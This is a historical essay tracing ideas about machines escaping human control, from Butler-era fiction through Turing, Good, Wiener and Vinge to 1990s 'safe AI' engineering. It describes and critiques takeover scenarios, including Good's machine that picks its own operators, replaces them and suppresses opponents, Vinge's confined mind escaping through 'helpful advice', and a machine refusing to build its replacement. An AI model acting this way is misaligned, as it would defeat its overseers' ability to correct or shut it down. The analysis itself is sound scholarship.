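Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" her chapter from *Erewhon*, which appeared seven years earlier and also has machines that reproduce and people whose bodies degenerate. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, his friend Eliza Savage may have planted the suspicion in a letter of September 1879. Eliot's title refers to Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race*, but many readers had taken the anonymous *Erewhon* for its sequel, so she could have been alluding to both.

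She had plenty of other material, though. She read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication and was a close friend of Herbert Spencer, an early advocate of evolution. Her partner, George Henry Lewes, wrote about whether animals are machines, and she saw scientific instruments on visits to laboratories. *Babbage Meets Darwin* concludes that she could have conceived the chapter without Butler. That is surely right, but it doesn't show that she did, and a note in the same work says that an implicit reference to *Erewhon* is possible and perhaps likely.

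On this evidence an allusion is more plausible than plagiarism, but nobody has proved either. The chapter's most striking idea is that Eliot's machines outdo humanity without needing to become conscious. That idea isn't Butler's, since he argued in *Erewhon* that machines might become conscious.

### Decay without a takeover

In Eliot's chapter, people decay before machines replace them. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people decay without being replaced, and the decay is a disaster by itself. As Taylor and Dorin summarise it, people live underground, where a global Machine meets all their bodily needs. They spend their time exchanging ideas, and their bodies have grown weak. A "mending apparatus" repairs the Machine's faults until the apparatus itself falls into disrepair, and the whole society collapses.

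In this story, an ordinary mechanical breakdown becomes a catastrophe because people can no longer live without the machine. No machine rules anyone or competes with people for the planet. Engineers would call the mending apparatus a single point of failure. They could add a second one, but the people would be as helpless as before.

John W. Campbell, an American science fiction writer and editor, imagined a gentler ending in "The Machine" (1935). The inhabitants of a distant planet build a thinking machine and have it make better versions of itself. The improved machine looks after all their basic needs, but their intelligence and civility decline and they begin to treat it as a god. It decides that its presence is bad for them and leaves so that they can learn to live independently. This safeguard depends on the machine understanding people's interests better than they do and acting on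 that understanding, and on people being able to survive its departure, which Forster's characters could not have done.

### Revolt in *R.U.R.*

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first performed in 1921, gave English the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, a company makes robots from biochemical material rather than metal. They look like people but work more cheaply, and the company leaves out capacities it considers superfluous, including feelings and the ability to reproduce. Robots also do most of the work in the company's factory, where people hold only the most senior positions.

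One of the factory's scientists then experiments with giving robots more human feelings, such as pain and irritability. The robots come to despise their masters and rise up against them. By the end they have killed every human but one, according to Luke Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

Čapek's robots have a grievance, unlike Eliot's machines, which would displace people without noticing them. The danger arises when someone changes the robots' design to make them capable of a grievance, without considering how irritable workers might respond to forced labour. Butler never described a failure this specific. But it also looks fairly easy to avoid, since the factory could have left the feelings out, and we can learn little from it about machines without feelings.

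The play also contains a safeguard. The robots can't make more of themselves without the secret formula for their living material, which the factory keeps in a safe. When the robots surround the building, the people inside realise that the formula is all they have to bargain with, because the robots will die out without it. Taylor and Dorin observe that, of the writers they review, only Čapek engages much with the idea that people might control how robots reproduce. The formula gives the robots a reason to negotiate rather than attack if they care about the future of their kind, but it can't physically stop them.

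### Asimov's laws and Williamson's obedient machines

Isaac Asimov was tired of this plot by the age of 20. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes his complaint about the "dull hundred-times-told tale" of robots that destroy their creator. Asimov agreed that knowledge has its dangers, but he rejected a retreat from knowledge, which is roughly what Butler had demanded. He wanted to write about robots as products of engineering, and an engineer would give a dangerous product safeguards. In 1940 he and Campbell formulated three, which first appeared in the story "Runaround" (1942):

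1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The laws fail in "Runaround" itself. A robot with a strong tendency to protect itself receives a weak order to approach a source of danger. The order draws the robot in, but the danger drives it back more strongly as it gets closer. The robot ends up circling at the distance where the two tendencies balance, without carrying out the order.

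The written laws shouldn't allow this. The Second Law outranks the Third, so even a weak order should override self-preservation. But in the robot's brain the laws act as forces of varying strength, and a strong lower-ranked law can cancel a weak higher-ranked one. Anyone who ranked rules on paper and then built them into a machine as adjustable weights would make the same mistake.

Another of Asimov's stories concerns the part of the First Law that forbids a robot to stand by while a human comes to harm. Robots keep "rescuing" people whose work briefly exposes them to fairly harmless levels of gamma radiation, so officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks that part. Clarke explains that this change undermines the rest of the law, because a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be free to let it fall.

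In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines harm people by following a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, they interfere with every aspect of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. They do this because they carry out the directive more thoroughly than anyone could have wanted, not because they have a grievance or are competing with anyone.

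The directive contains three duties but no rule for when they conflict, which is part of the problem. If a man orders a machine to let him climb a cliff, it can't both obey him and guard him. Asimov's laws do have such a rule, but it favours protection, so a robot that applied the First Law strictly would have the same reason to keep him off the cliff. The definition of "harm" is also a problem. If it includes injuries but not lost freedom, a machine that runs people's lives for them does no harm by that definition, and even a lobotomy might count as the lesser harm. The ISO/IEC definition of harm also leaves out lost freedom.

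*AI Risk & Opportunity* classifies Williamson's story under the "fragility and complexity of human values" and "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a machine achieving its goal in a way its makers never intended. Both labels fit, but Williamson only supplied an example for the theories behind them to explain, and other people worked out those theories about sixty years later.

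### How Taylor and Dorin sort these visions

Taylor and Dorin group the visions of this period by their consequences. The most prominent theme is takeover, in which machines displace humanity as the dominant intelligent species. The second is human evolution, which includes the decay that Eliot and Forster described and the hope of the scientist J. D. Bernal, who suggested in 1929 that people would improve themselves by replacing parts of their bodies with synthetic ones. The last is society, which covers people's servitude to machines and what they might do with their time if machines met all their needs.

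This grouping works well for comparing imagined futures, but it is less helpful for anyone who wants to prevent them. Artificial beings outlive humanity in both *R.U.R.* and Campbell's earlier story "The Last Evolution" (1932). In *R.U.R.* the robots kill the people, whereas in Campbell's story the killers are invaders from another solar system and the machines are on humanity's side, so a safeguard against robots would not change the outcome. The grouping also has no heading for harmful obedience, mainly because Taylor and Dorin were looking for machines that reproduce and evolve, and so left out Asimov's laws and Williamson's story.

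Taylor and Dorin's survey shows an important change after Butler, whose machines improved only as fast as people could invent. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929) and Campbell's "The Last Evolution", machines design their own successors. One of the last humans in Campbell's story predicts that the machines will leap ahead "overnight" where flesh took thousands of years. Taylor and Dorin see this as a forerunner of the "technological singularity", a profound change in civilisation that some people expect once machines become more intelligent than their makers.

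Taylor and Dorin also claim that when current debates acknowledge their history at all, they "rarely look back further" than the first digital computers of the 1940s and 1950s. They give no count to support this, and the examples are mixed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* begins with Butler in 1863 but goes straight from him to *R.U.R.*, omitting Marshall and Eliot. MIT Technology Review's *Fearsome Machines* (2017) goes back to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery, but omits Butler and all of the fiction. Burden et al. mention both Butler and Asimov. A safer claim is that people still remember Butler and Asimov but know much less about the writers between them.

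Taylor and Dorin describe the present debate as continuing a conversation that has lasted more than 150 years, which is partly true. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, and Asimov was reacting to *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* But hardly anyone could have read Marshall before 1994, and Eliot may have reached her ideas without Butler's help. At times these writers reached similar ideas independently.

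### What the fiction contributed

By 1947, fiction writers had described some quite specific failures: a society depends on a repair system that nobody can repair, a scientist changes a robot's motives without thinking through the effects, and two sensible rules cancel each other out. In the engineers' procedure, these would count as a start on the list of hazards.

Stories can't help much with the next step, which is to estimate how likely each hazard is. An author decides how a story ends, so a failure in fiction shows only that someone could imagine it. Authors also need things to go wrong. Asimov recalled his "great relief" that the ambiguities in the Three Laws kept giving him new plots, and laws that always worked would have given him far fewer.

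The stories also provided no method of prevention. The Three Laws most resemble one, but Asimov built them into "positronic" brains, a technology he invented for the purpose. He could therefore show robots misjudging what counts as harm or who counts as human without explaining how a machine could judge either. Clarke remarks that a fiction writer need only embed the laws in the robots' positronic pathways, "whatever they may be". An engineer would have to know what the pathways were, how to write a law into them, and how to check that it was still there after a repair.

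The stories did reach engineers. Clarke reports that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, Unimate, in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov's *I, Robot*. Even so, a factory that installed a robot would have needed its own way of keeping workers clear of the moving arm.

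## Loss of control as a technical problem, from Turing to Vinge

From the 1940s a few mathematicians had real computers to think about, and some of them tried to work out what later machines might do. A novelist could give a machine whatever abilities the plot required, but the mathematicians could point to small programs, such as one that played draughts, and explain how a better one might come about. They also faced the practical question of why nobody would simply switch the machine off, which a novelist could avoid. Their answers changed considerably between 1951 and 1993.

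### Turing's use of *Erewhon*

Turing (1951) predicted that machines would take control in a radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, in which a panel debated each guest's presentation. Regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Peter Hilton, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

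Turing described how a machine might learn from experience, then considered what would happen if people built one that could think. He supposed that intellectuals would oppose it for fear of losing their jobs. Thinking machines, he thought, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would never die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

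So Turing knew Butler's idea and applied it to computers, but his reasoning was different. The machines in the novel never take control, so Turing must have had in mind the treatise within it that warns against them. That treatise relies heavily on people's growing dependence on useful machines, which could happen even if the machines were quite stupid. Turing's argument depended instead on machines becoming cleverer than people.

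Turing's two reasons for expecting machines to surpass human intelligence, that they wouldn't die and could converse with each other, are not conclusive. A machine that never dies can keep accumulating knowledge, whereas much of a human expert's skill is lost when she dies. But a machine that learns badly could run for centuries without becoming clever, and conversation helps only if the machines have something to teach each other. Turing also didn't explain how a thinking machine would gain power over anybody, and cleverness alone doesn't guarantee it, since plenty of clever people work for less clever ones.

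Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark of Turing's from 1951, in which he imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even if this worked, Turing thought, people would feel greatly humbled as a species.

### Machines that build better machines

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design early computers, was developing a theory of automata that could build other automata. Ordinary experience suggests that a machine has to be more complicated than whatever it makes, as a clock factory is far more complicated than a clock. If this were always true, each generation of machines would be simpler than the one before, and the line would soon end.

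In 1948, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, von Neumann suggested that this rule holds only below "a certain minimum level" of complication, and that above it an automaton could reproduce itself or construct something higher. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he said that above a critical size the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

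A small calculation shows how much depends on which side of the threshold a machine falls. (It is only an illustration, and neither von Neumann nor Good used it.) Give the first machine an ability of 100, and suppose that every machine designs a successor with *r* times its own ability. Then:

ability after *n* generations = 100 × *r*ⁿ

| Generation | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
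| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 59 | 100 | 161 |
| 10 | 35 | 100 | 259 |
| 20 | 12 | 100 | 673 |

A value of *r* slightly below 1 leads to decline, and one slightly above it leads to growth that never stops. That growth can still be slow. With *r* at 1.1, ability doubles about every seven generations, so if each generation took five years to design and build, it would double about every 36 years. Growth is much faster if better machines also work faster. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes 1/1.1 of the time of the one before. The total then never exceeds 11 years, however many generations there are. In practice, something would slow this down, such as the time needed to make the parts.

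The value of *r* can also change between generations. If the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, *r* is always above 1 but ability levels off at about 121. An explosion therefore requires gains that don't shrink too quickly and generations that don't take too long. Von Neumann didn't establish either condition, and he was describing complexity rather than intelligence. The quoted passages also contain no hint that this might be dangerous.

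### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, applied the same idea to intelligence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. "The important thing," he added, "will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." Good didn't say how anyone would define that aim or build it into a machine, and Williamson's 1947 story had already shown how machines with roughly that aim might behave.

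In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the route in more detail. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million were in human form, so the early stages seemed to be the hard part. Once people had built the lizard-level machine, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one equal to a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

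Some of this is playful ("Oracles of the world unite!"), but Good also noticed complications. A selfish machine might refuse to design a better one, because the better one would replace it. Its position would be much like that of people building the first machine, since it too would be making something cleverer than itself without knowing whether it could rely on the result. Good proposed to get round the machine's refusal by letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted there to be only one oracle eventually, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines could not come into conflict. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it didn't.

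The best-known version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note reprinted in *Good 1964*, a flyingpenguin blog post about the paper. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

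The first step of this argument holds up fairly well. If a person can design the ultraintelligent machine, and the machine is a far better designer than any person, it should be able to design something better than itself, provided something better is possible. One weakness is that Good compared the machine with a single person, whereas large teams design computers, and a machine could be better than any one engineer but no better than the whole team. The later steps have a bigger gap, because his definition compares the machine only with people. It implies nothing about how much the tenth machine can improve on the ninth, and the gains might shrink, as they do in the example that levels off at 121. "Unquestionably" was too strong, and Good himself had raised the possibility of a ceiling in 1962.

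Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, so long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that people so seldom said this outside science fiction. His condition makes the machine the source of the method for controlling it, so people could trust the method only if the machine were already docile. If it weren't, its advice would be useless or harmful. On a more charitable reading, the first machine might be only a little cleverer than people and easy enough to check, and could help them control the next one, though Good didn't spell this out.

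However, his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of the rest discusses how the brain might work and how to build an artificial one from large networks of artificial neurons, rather than warning of the dangers. He expected later machines to come entirely from earlier machines and declined to guess what principles they would use.

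### Wiener on the purpose put into a machine

An intelligence explosion requires a machine that beats people at everything. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that a much more limited machine could already be dangerous. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He too mentioned Butler. In his view people had dismissed Butler's prediction because they believed that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in, and inferred that they could always step in and change what the machine did. Wiener thought this was wrong, for the following reasons:

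1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people.
2. A machine can go beyond some of its designers' limitations and do things they didn't foresee.
3. People can prevent harm only if they understand what a machine is doing before it has finished.
4. If a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for that, people must make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want.

To show that machines could surpass their designers in more than speed, Wiener pointed to IBM's draughts program, written by the engineer Arthur Samuel. A simple draughts program gives numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games, looks for the weights that would have corresponded best to winning, and uses them in the next game. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this,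 such machines could beat the person who had programmed them, although they were still clumsy in the endgame.

Wiener exaggerated when he concluded that the programs had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel's program could make only legal draughts moves, and Samuel could stop it whenever he liked. But his program does support the claim that a programmer who wrote every rule may be unable to say what the program will do next, or why. Good had suggested in 1959 that people would naturally say in such cases that a machine had made a "judgement". He also mentioned a program that had to prove that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. It compared the triangle with its mirror image and found the two congruent, which was a better proof than its programmers would have thought of.

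Wiener compared the difficulty of stopping a machine to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have good muscles, but he can't stand up because he gets no sense of his position from his muscles and tendons. Similarly, the people in charge of a machine may have a working off switch but not realise until too late that they should use it. This problem can arise even with a machine that has no ability to resist being switched off.

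Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes bottles nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His more serious example was a learning machine that decides when to fire missiles. It can't learn from real nuclear wars, because the number needed to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. Its designers would have to train it on a war game whose rules they made up. If those rules defined victory differently from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that people should therefore be quite sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

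Wiener's bottle factory example doesn't quite fit his argument about machine speed. Six months is a long time, and the machine isn't too fast for its owner to stop. The owner fails because his debts build up before he learns that the bottles aren't selling. Even a slow machine can do this kind of damage if the warning comes too late.

Wiener's conclusion is also conditional, so engineers have another way to avoid the problem. They can slow the machine down, cap the number of bottles, or require a person to approve each order. The warning applies most strongly to machines that are used for their speed, as with missiles, because slowing them down would make them less useful. For those cases, Wiener offered no way to check that a purpose was the right one, beyond urging people to use their imaginations to the full.

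Wiener had another, weaker argument. He wrote that slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. A clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up dominating him. Wiener thought that as machines operated at a higher level, they would likewise come closer to the dominance Butler foresaw. But the philosopher had his own wishes before he was enslaved, while a machine has only whatever wishes, if any, its makers and its training have given it. Wiener needed some reason to think that these would resemble the philosopher's.

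### Why switching it off may fail

By 1970 Good was more worried about control. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and stressed its dangers as well as its promise. In a passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he responded to the suggestion that people should be ready to cut the power by saying that "it is not as simple as that".

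The machine he described begins by recommending who should operate it and that they be paid well. It selects older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it replaces the operators with robots, leaving no person at the switch. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should that of politicians.

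A cautious owner could block the first of these steps by giving the machine no say in who operates it. This is sound advice, but it might be hard to follow for long. An organisation that had benefited for years from the machine's recommendations on medicine and finance would need a reason to ignore its recommendations about staff, each of which would look sensible at the time. The story is close to Butler's account of dependence, except that people depend on machines for advice instead of steam power. It also assumes, without argument, that the machine prefers to stay switched on.

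Good then considered what would happen if people died out and the machines carried on. If machines can't be conscious, he wrote, there would be "only a zombie world", complex but pointless. George Eliot had described nearly the same planet in 1879. Good gave a world with nobody in it a utility of zero, and he thought many human societies, with a few people living in luxury and most in misery, had a utility below zero. By that reckoning, the zombie world would be preferable to those societies. Few people who worry about AI would accept this, but it shows that someone can take the danger seriously without sharing the usual view of how bad the outcome would be.

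He also proposed that an association start considering the consequences of an early ultraintelligent machine, which he thought would be large enough to justify this even if the chance of one was small. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980.

### Vinge's locked room

One possible response to what Good wrote about the off switch is to isolate the machine so that it can't influence appointments or anything else. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, held that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results, and use them safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, rejected this view in *Technological Singularity* (1993), which he first presented that March at a symposium sponsored by NASA.

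Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes, with only limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out over a period of years in the prisoner's time. Each of those years would last about half a minute for the masters. In the version that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, the prisoner gives "helpful advice" that incidentally sets him free. He called a mind that was only faster than ours "weakly" superhuman, and expected minds that were also better to differ from ours far more profoundly.

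Thinking faster would not by itself let a confined machine escape. A prisoner in a sealed cell with no tools and nobody to talk to could think for a thousand years and still be there. Vinge came close to admitting this when he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. His argument is strong because nobody would build such a machine and then ignore it. People would want its designs and medical advice, and whenever they acted on a useful answer, the machine would affect the outside world in a way it had chosen. Confinement would be safe only if people could check the answers for hidden consequences, which is hard when they don't fully understand the work.

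Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Safety measures don't always have that effect. Good brakes let a train run faster, and passengers prefer a railway that has them. Vinge's argument is more plausible between enemies. In 1966, in a passage reprinted in the same timeline, Maxwell Cade had described nations that must either restrict what a machine knows, and so lose its best advice, or tell it everything and in effect surrender control. He expected some nation to tell it everything and the rest to follow or submit.

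Vinge argued that if superhuman intelligence was possible, competition would lead somebody to build it, even if every government was terrified of it. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity. Von Neumann had used the word for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them, though Vinge thought von Neumann was thinking of ordinary technical progress.

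Vinge criticised Good for describing the runaway without following up its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The comparison omits that people will design at least the first of these machines, whereas rabbits had no part in designing humans. Vinge conceded later in the paper that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions.

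### Pinker's objection

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay about Wiener, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who expect machines to seize power confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence, in his view, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. Human beings like to dominate their rivals, he says, because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains that way, and nobody has to build that desire into a computer.

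This is correct but incomplete, and it weakens some of the older arguments. Wiener's philosopher wants his own way because he is human. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked up, so he assumed a human wish to be free without giving a reason why a machine would have it. Turing didn't mention motives.

But the objection doesn't apply to the bottle factory, which harms its owner simply by pursuing its goal of making bottles. This kind of danger requires only a badly chosen goal and a machine with enough ability to pursue it. In 1959, Good also treated a machine's aim as something that people would have to give it. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, later made a similar argument. It said the danger was that human survival requires scarce resources, which an AI might put to some other use, and it dismissed resentful, rebellious robots as science fiction.

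Pinker knows this reply and calls such scenarios "self-refuting". They assume that people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine would foolishly give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine itself would have to be able to rewire human brains, yet be so stupid that it caused havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He thinks that weighing conflicting goals sensibly is part of intelligence, so engineers could hardly leave it out by mistake.

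Pinker's point about the machine's stupidity conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and goals. If the two are separate, a machine might understand that the factory's owner doesn't want unsaleable bottles and carry on making them because its goal is to make bottles. Pinker could answer that people will train machines to act on what they understand of our wishes. Perhaps they will, but somebody has to do that work and check that it has succeeded.

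Pinker's point about testing is better. People try out new machines before relying on them, and they usually hand over power a little at a time, so they would have many chances to notice a factory that made too many bottles. The point is harder to apply to Wiener's missile machine, because nobody can test it in the conditions that matter. Pinker also argues that a machine without human cooperation would be no more than a brain in a vat, and that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer is not to build one. Good's story about the operators partly answers the first argument, since his machine gets its power through human cooperation. Vinge's point about competition answers the second, if he was right that someone will always go ahead.

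The reply to Pinker is also limited, because a bad goal alone leads to harm but not to loss of control. The owner of an ordinary factory notices the bottles and stops the line. People lose control only when they can't correct the goal, either because they learn too late, as in Wiener, or because the machine has arranged things so that they don't try, as in Good. Showing that a particular machine is dangerous in this way therefore requires showing both that its goal is bad and that people can't correct it.

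### Why no research programme followed

Good's hope for 1980 was not fulfilled, as no association appeared in the 1970s. His proposal seems to have attracted almost no attention for decades. In the 22 years between Turing's talk and the early 1970s, three well-known mathematicians had published related ideas, some of them in prominent places such as *Science*, which printed Wiener's article. This raises the question of why so little came of their ideas, though nobody can prove the answer.

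Part of the reason must be that researchers had nothing to experiment on. Wiener's best example was a program that could beat its author at draughts, and chess programs played at the level of a fair amateur. A researcher who wanted to study how a machine might mislead its operators had no machine that could hold a conversation. Nor was there a product whose hazards could be listed, as the ISO/IEC procedure requires.

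Samuel was also unimpressed by Wiener's warning, and his opinion carried some weight because he had written the draughts program that served as Wiener's chief evidence. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers and expected them to remain far simpler than the brain. Samuel preferred that paper. He wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that it was a pity Wiener hadn't lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified. But Samuel was judging by the computers of 1981, which had indeed done much more good than harm, and Wiener's warning was about more advanced machines.

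Newspapers and magazines did report the worry, usually as a very old one. Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) began with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction magazines. Wiener had used the sorcerer's apprentice himself. The stories made his point easy to grasp, but also easy to dismiss as folklore. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that computers might get the upper hand, and blamed "intellectual laziness" about what machines can and can't do. This was a criticism of the public, and it gave young scientists no problem to work on.

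Failed forecasts probably made warnings about loss of control less credible. Good's date of 1978 passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years.

There were also very few people involved. *AI Risk & Opportunity* has nine entries for 1951 to 1993, of which three are for Good alone and two others are partly or wholly about novels. Good returned to the subject every few years. Turing and Wiener cited Butler, Good cited Turing, and Vinge quoted Good, but they were passing on a worry rather than building on a result. Nobody tried to prove anything about Wiener's condition about purposes or published a correction to Good's argument.

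The most interesting reason is that several of the arguments implied there was little point in doing research beforehand. Good expected a docile machine to tell people how to control it. In 1982 he wondered whether the philosophical problems of ethics, unsolved after 2,500 years, might have to wait until people could put them to an ultraintelligent machine. Anyone who believes this will want to build the machine first. The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar position in 1988 for a different reason. He agreed that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but thought that an asteroid or a deadly virus would eventually destroy any civilisation that failed to develop them.

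Vinge believed that neither confinement nor rules would control a superhuman machine, and that nobody could prevent one from emerging. He proposed work on what he called intelligence amplification, in which people become more capable by working closely with computers, rather than research into better confinement or rules. His suggested projects included chess tournaments for teams of humans and machines. He had hoped that this approach would prove clearly safer, but admitted that some of it looked "a little scary" too.

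## The first uses of "safe AI", among control and safety engineers

While Vinge was writing about superhuman machines, companies were already using AI to control industrial equipment. Some tried neural networks, but the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. Before anyone used AI in a safety-critical system, one whose failure can injure people or cause serious damage, someone had to show that it was safe enough. The usual methods for doing so did not suit AI. The earliest documented use of "safe AI" comes from engineers working on this problem.

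Engineers had not been studying the safety of ordinary software for long either. Nancy Leveson's survey *Software safety* (1986) still described the subject as a relatively new research area and concentrated on open questions. *Safety critical aspects of real-time expert systems* (Malcolm, 1991) described a research programme that compared the approaches of several sectors concerned with safety-critical systems, including AI and software engineering, in the hope of bringing them closer together. Harald Ruess and Simon Burton, in *Safe AI*, point to an earlier report that the computer scientist John Rushby wrote for NASA in 1988. So engineers were worrying about the safety of AI programs at least six years before the first known use of the phrase "safe AI".

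### Rodd's keynote

M. G. Rodd gave his keynote, "Safe AI – is this possible?", at the Hong Kong workshop, which the library record for the IFAC proceedings dates to 12–14 December 1994. The proceedings came out on 15 May 1995, which would explain why Ruess and Burton cite the keynote as 1994 while Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite it as 1995 in a footnote. A journal version may also have appeared in 1995, but the title was already on the Hong Kong programme in 1994.

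Rodd worked on real-time control at the University of Wales in Swansea. Two other keynotes in the IFAC volume suggest what he meant by "safe". One, by L. Motus, was about how safety and reliability requirements affect the specification of control systems. The other, by G. J. Suski and colleagues, was about the safety implications of new kinds of software.

When Rodd asked at the workshop whether safe AI is possible, he very probably meant to ask whether AI can be dependable enough to run a plant. The best evidence is a paper he co-wrote for the same workshop, *An Approach to the Design of Expert Systems for Hard Real-Time Control* (Jones and Rodd, 1994). Jones and Rodd examined the expert-system tools then available for real-time use and concluded that they were not reliable enough and could not fully guarantee a response on time. They proposed a simpler program for running the rules, designed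 so that engineers could include redundant software to protect against failure.

The wording and date of Rodd's title are therefore well established, and its meaning is fairly clear. It is much less certain that he was the first to use the phrase. Library catalogues usually record only titles and abstracts, so they could miss an engineer's use of "safe AI" in the middle of a 1987 conference paper.

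"AI safety" is harder to date. No use of that exact phrase from before 2000 has turned up in the engineering literature. The medical AI researcher John Fox came close in April 2001, when he titled a mailing-list message "Safety in AI decision making and planning systems". Rodd could have used the phrase in 1994, but he and his colleagues mostly wrote about "expert systems" or "intelligent control", and they didn't need to name a field because they already worked in safety engineering.

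### How a search for the phrase goes wrong

Many titles from the period contain both "artificial intelligence" and "safety" but aren't about the safety of AI itself. Zerkani and Baker (1994), in *Artificial Intelligence In Safety Engineering*, considered how AI could help safety engineers. They argued that numerical models and algorithms can't fully describe engineering, which also relies on reasoning and rules of thumb, and that AI might supply these. They saw AI as a way to help reduce the danger from engineered products, whereas Rodd's title treats AI as the possible source of danger.

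The distinction is not always clear. Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, specified a safety module that checks what the rest of a system is doing. They wrote it as a production system, a set of if-then rules, in the AI programming language OPS83. The AI is again a tool, but its task is to guarantee the safety of the whole system. If one of its rules is wrong, the system loses its protection, so anyone relying on the module has to ask whether the AI itself is safe. DeCoste (1991) wanted controllers to reason about a physical system so that they could detect and avoid dangerous situations, including new ones, while still pursuing their performance goals. This raises a similar difficulty, because people will depend more on such a controller's reasoning as it improves.

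Catalogue entries cause further confusion. The publisher's page for *Artificial Intelligence in Real-Time Control 1992*, which Rodd edited with a Dutch colleague, gives a publication date of 2014 (Rodd and Verbruggen, 2014). The keywords in Malcolm's record include "safety; AI", so a search that ignored punctuation would find "safety AI", a phrase Malcolm may never have used. The publisher of Nordland's paper warns that a machine added the paper's keywords.

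Rodd's question was less original than its familiar title can make it look. People were asking whether many kinds of computer system, including AI, could be safe. In September 1994, three months before the Hong Kong workshop, Summerfield (1994) asked almost the same thing about ordinary software in *Are "Safe" Computer Systems Possible?* Weld and Etzioni also called for safe software agents that year.

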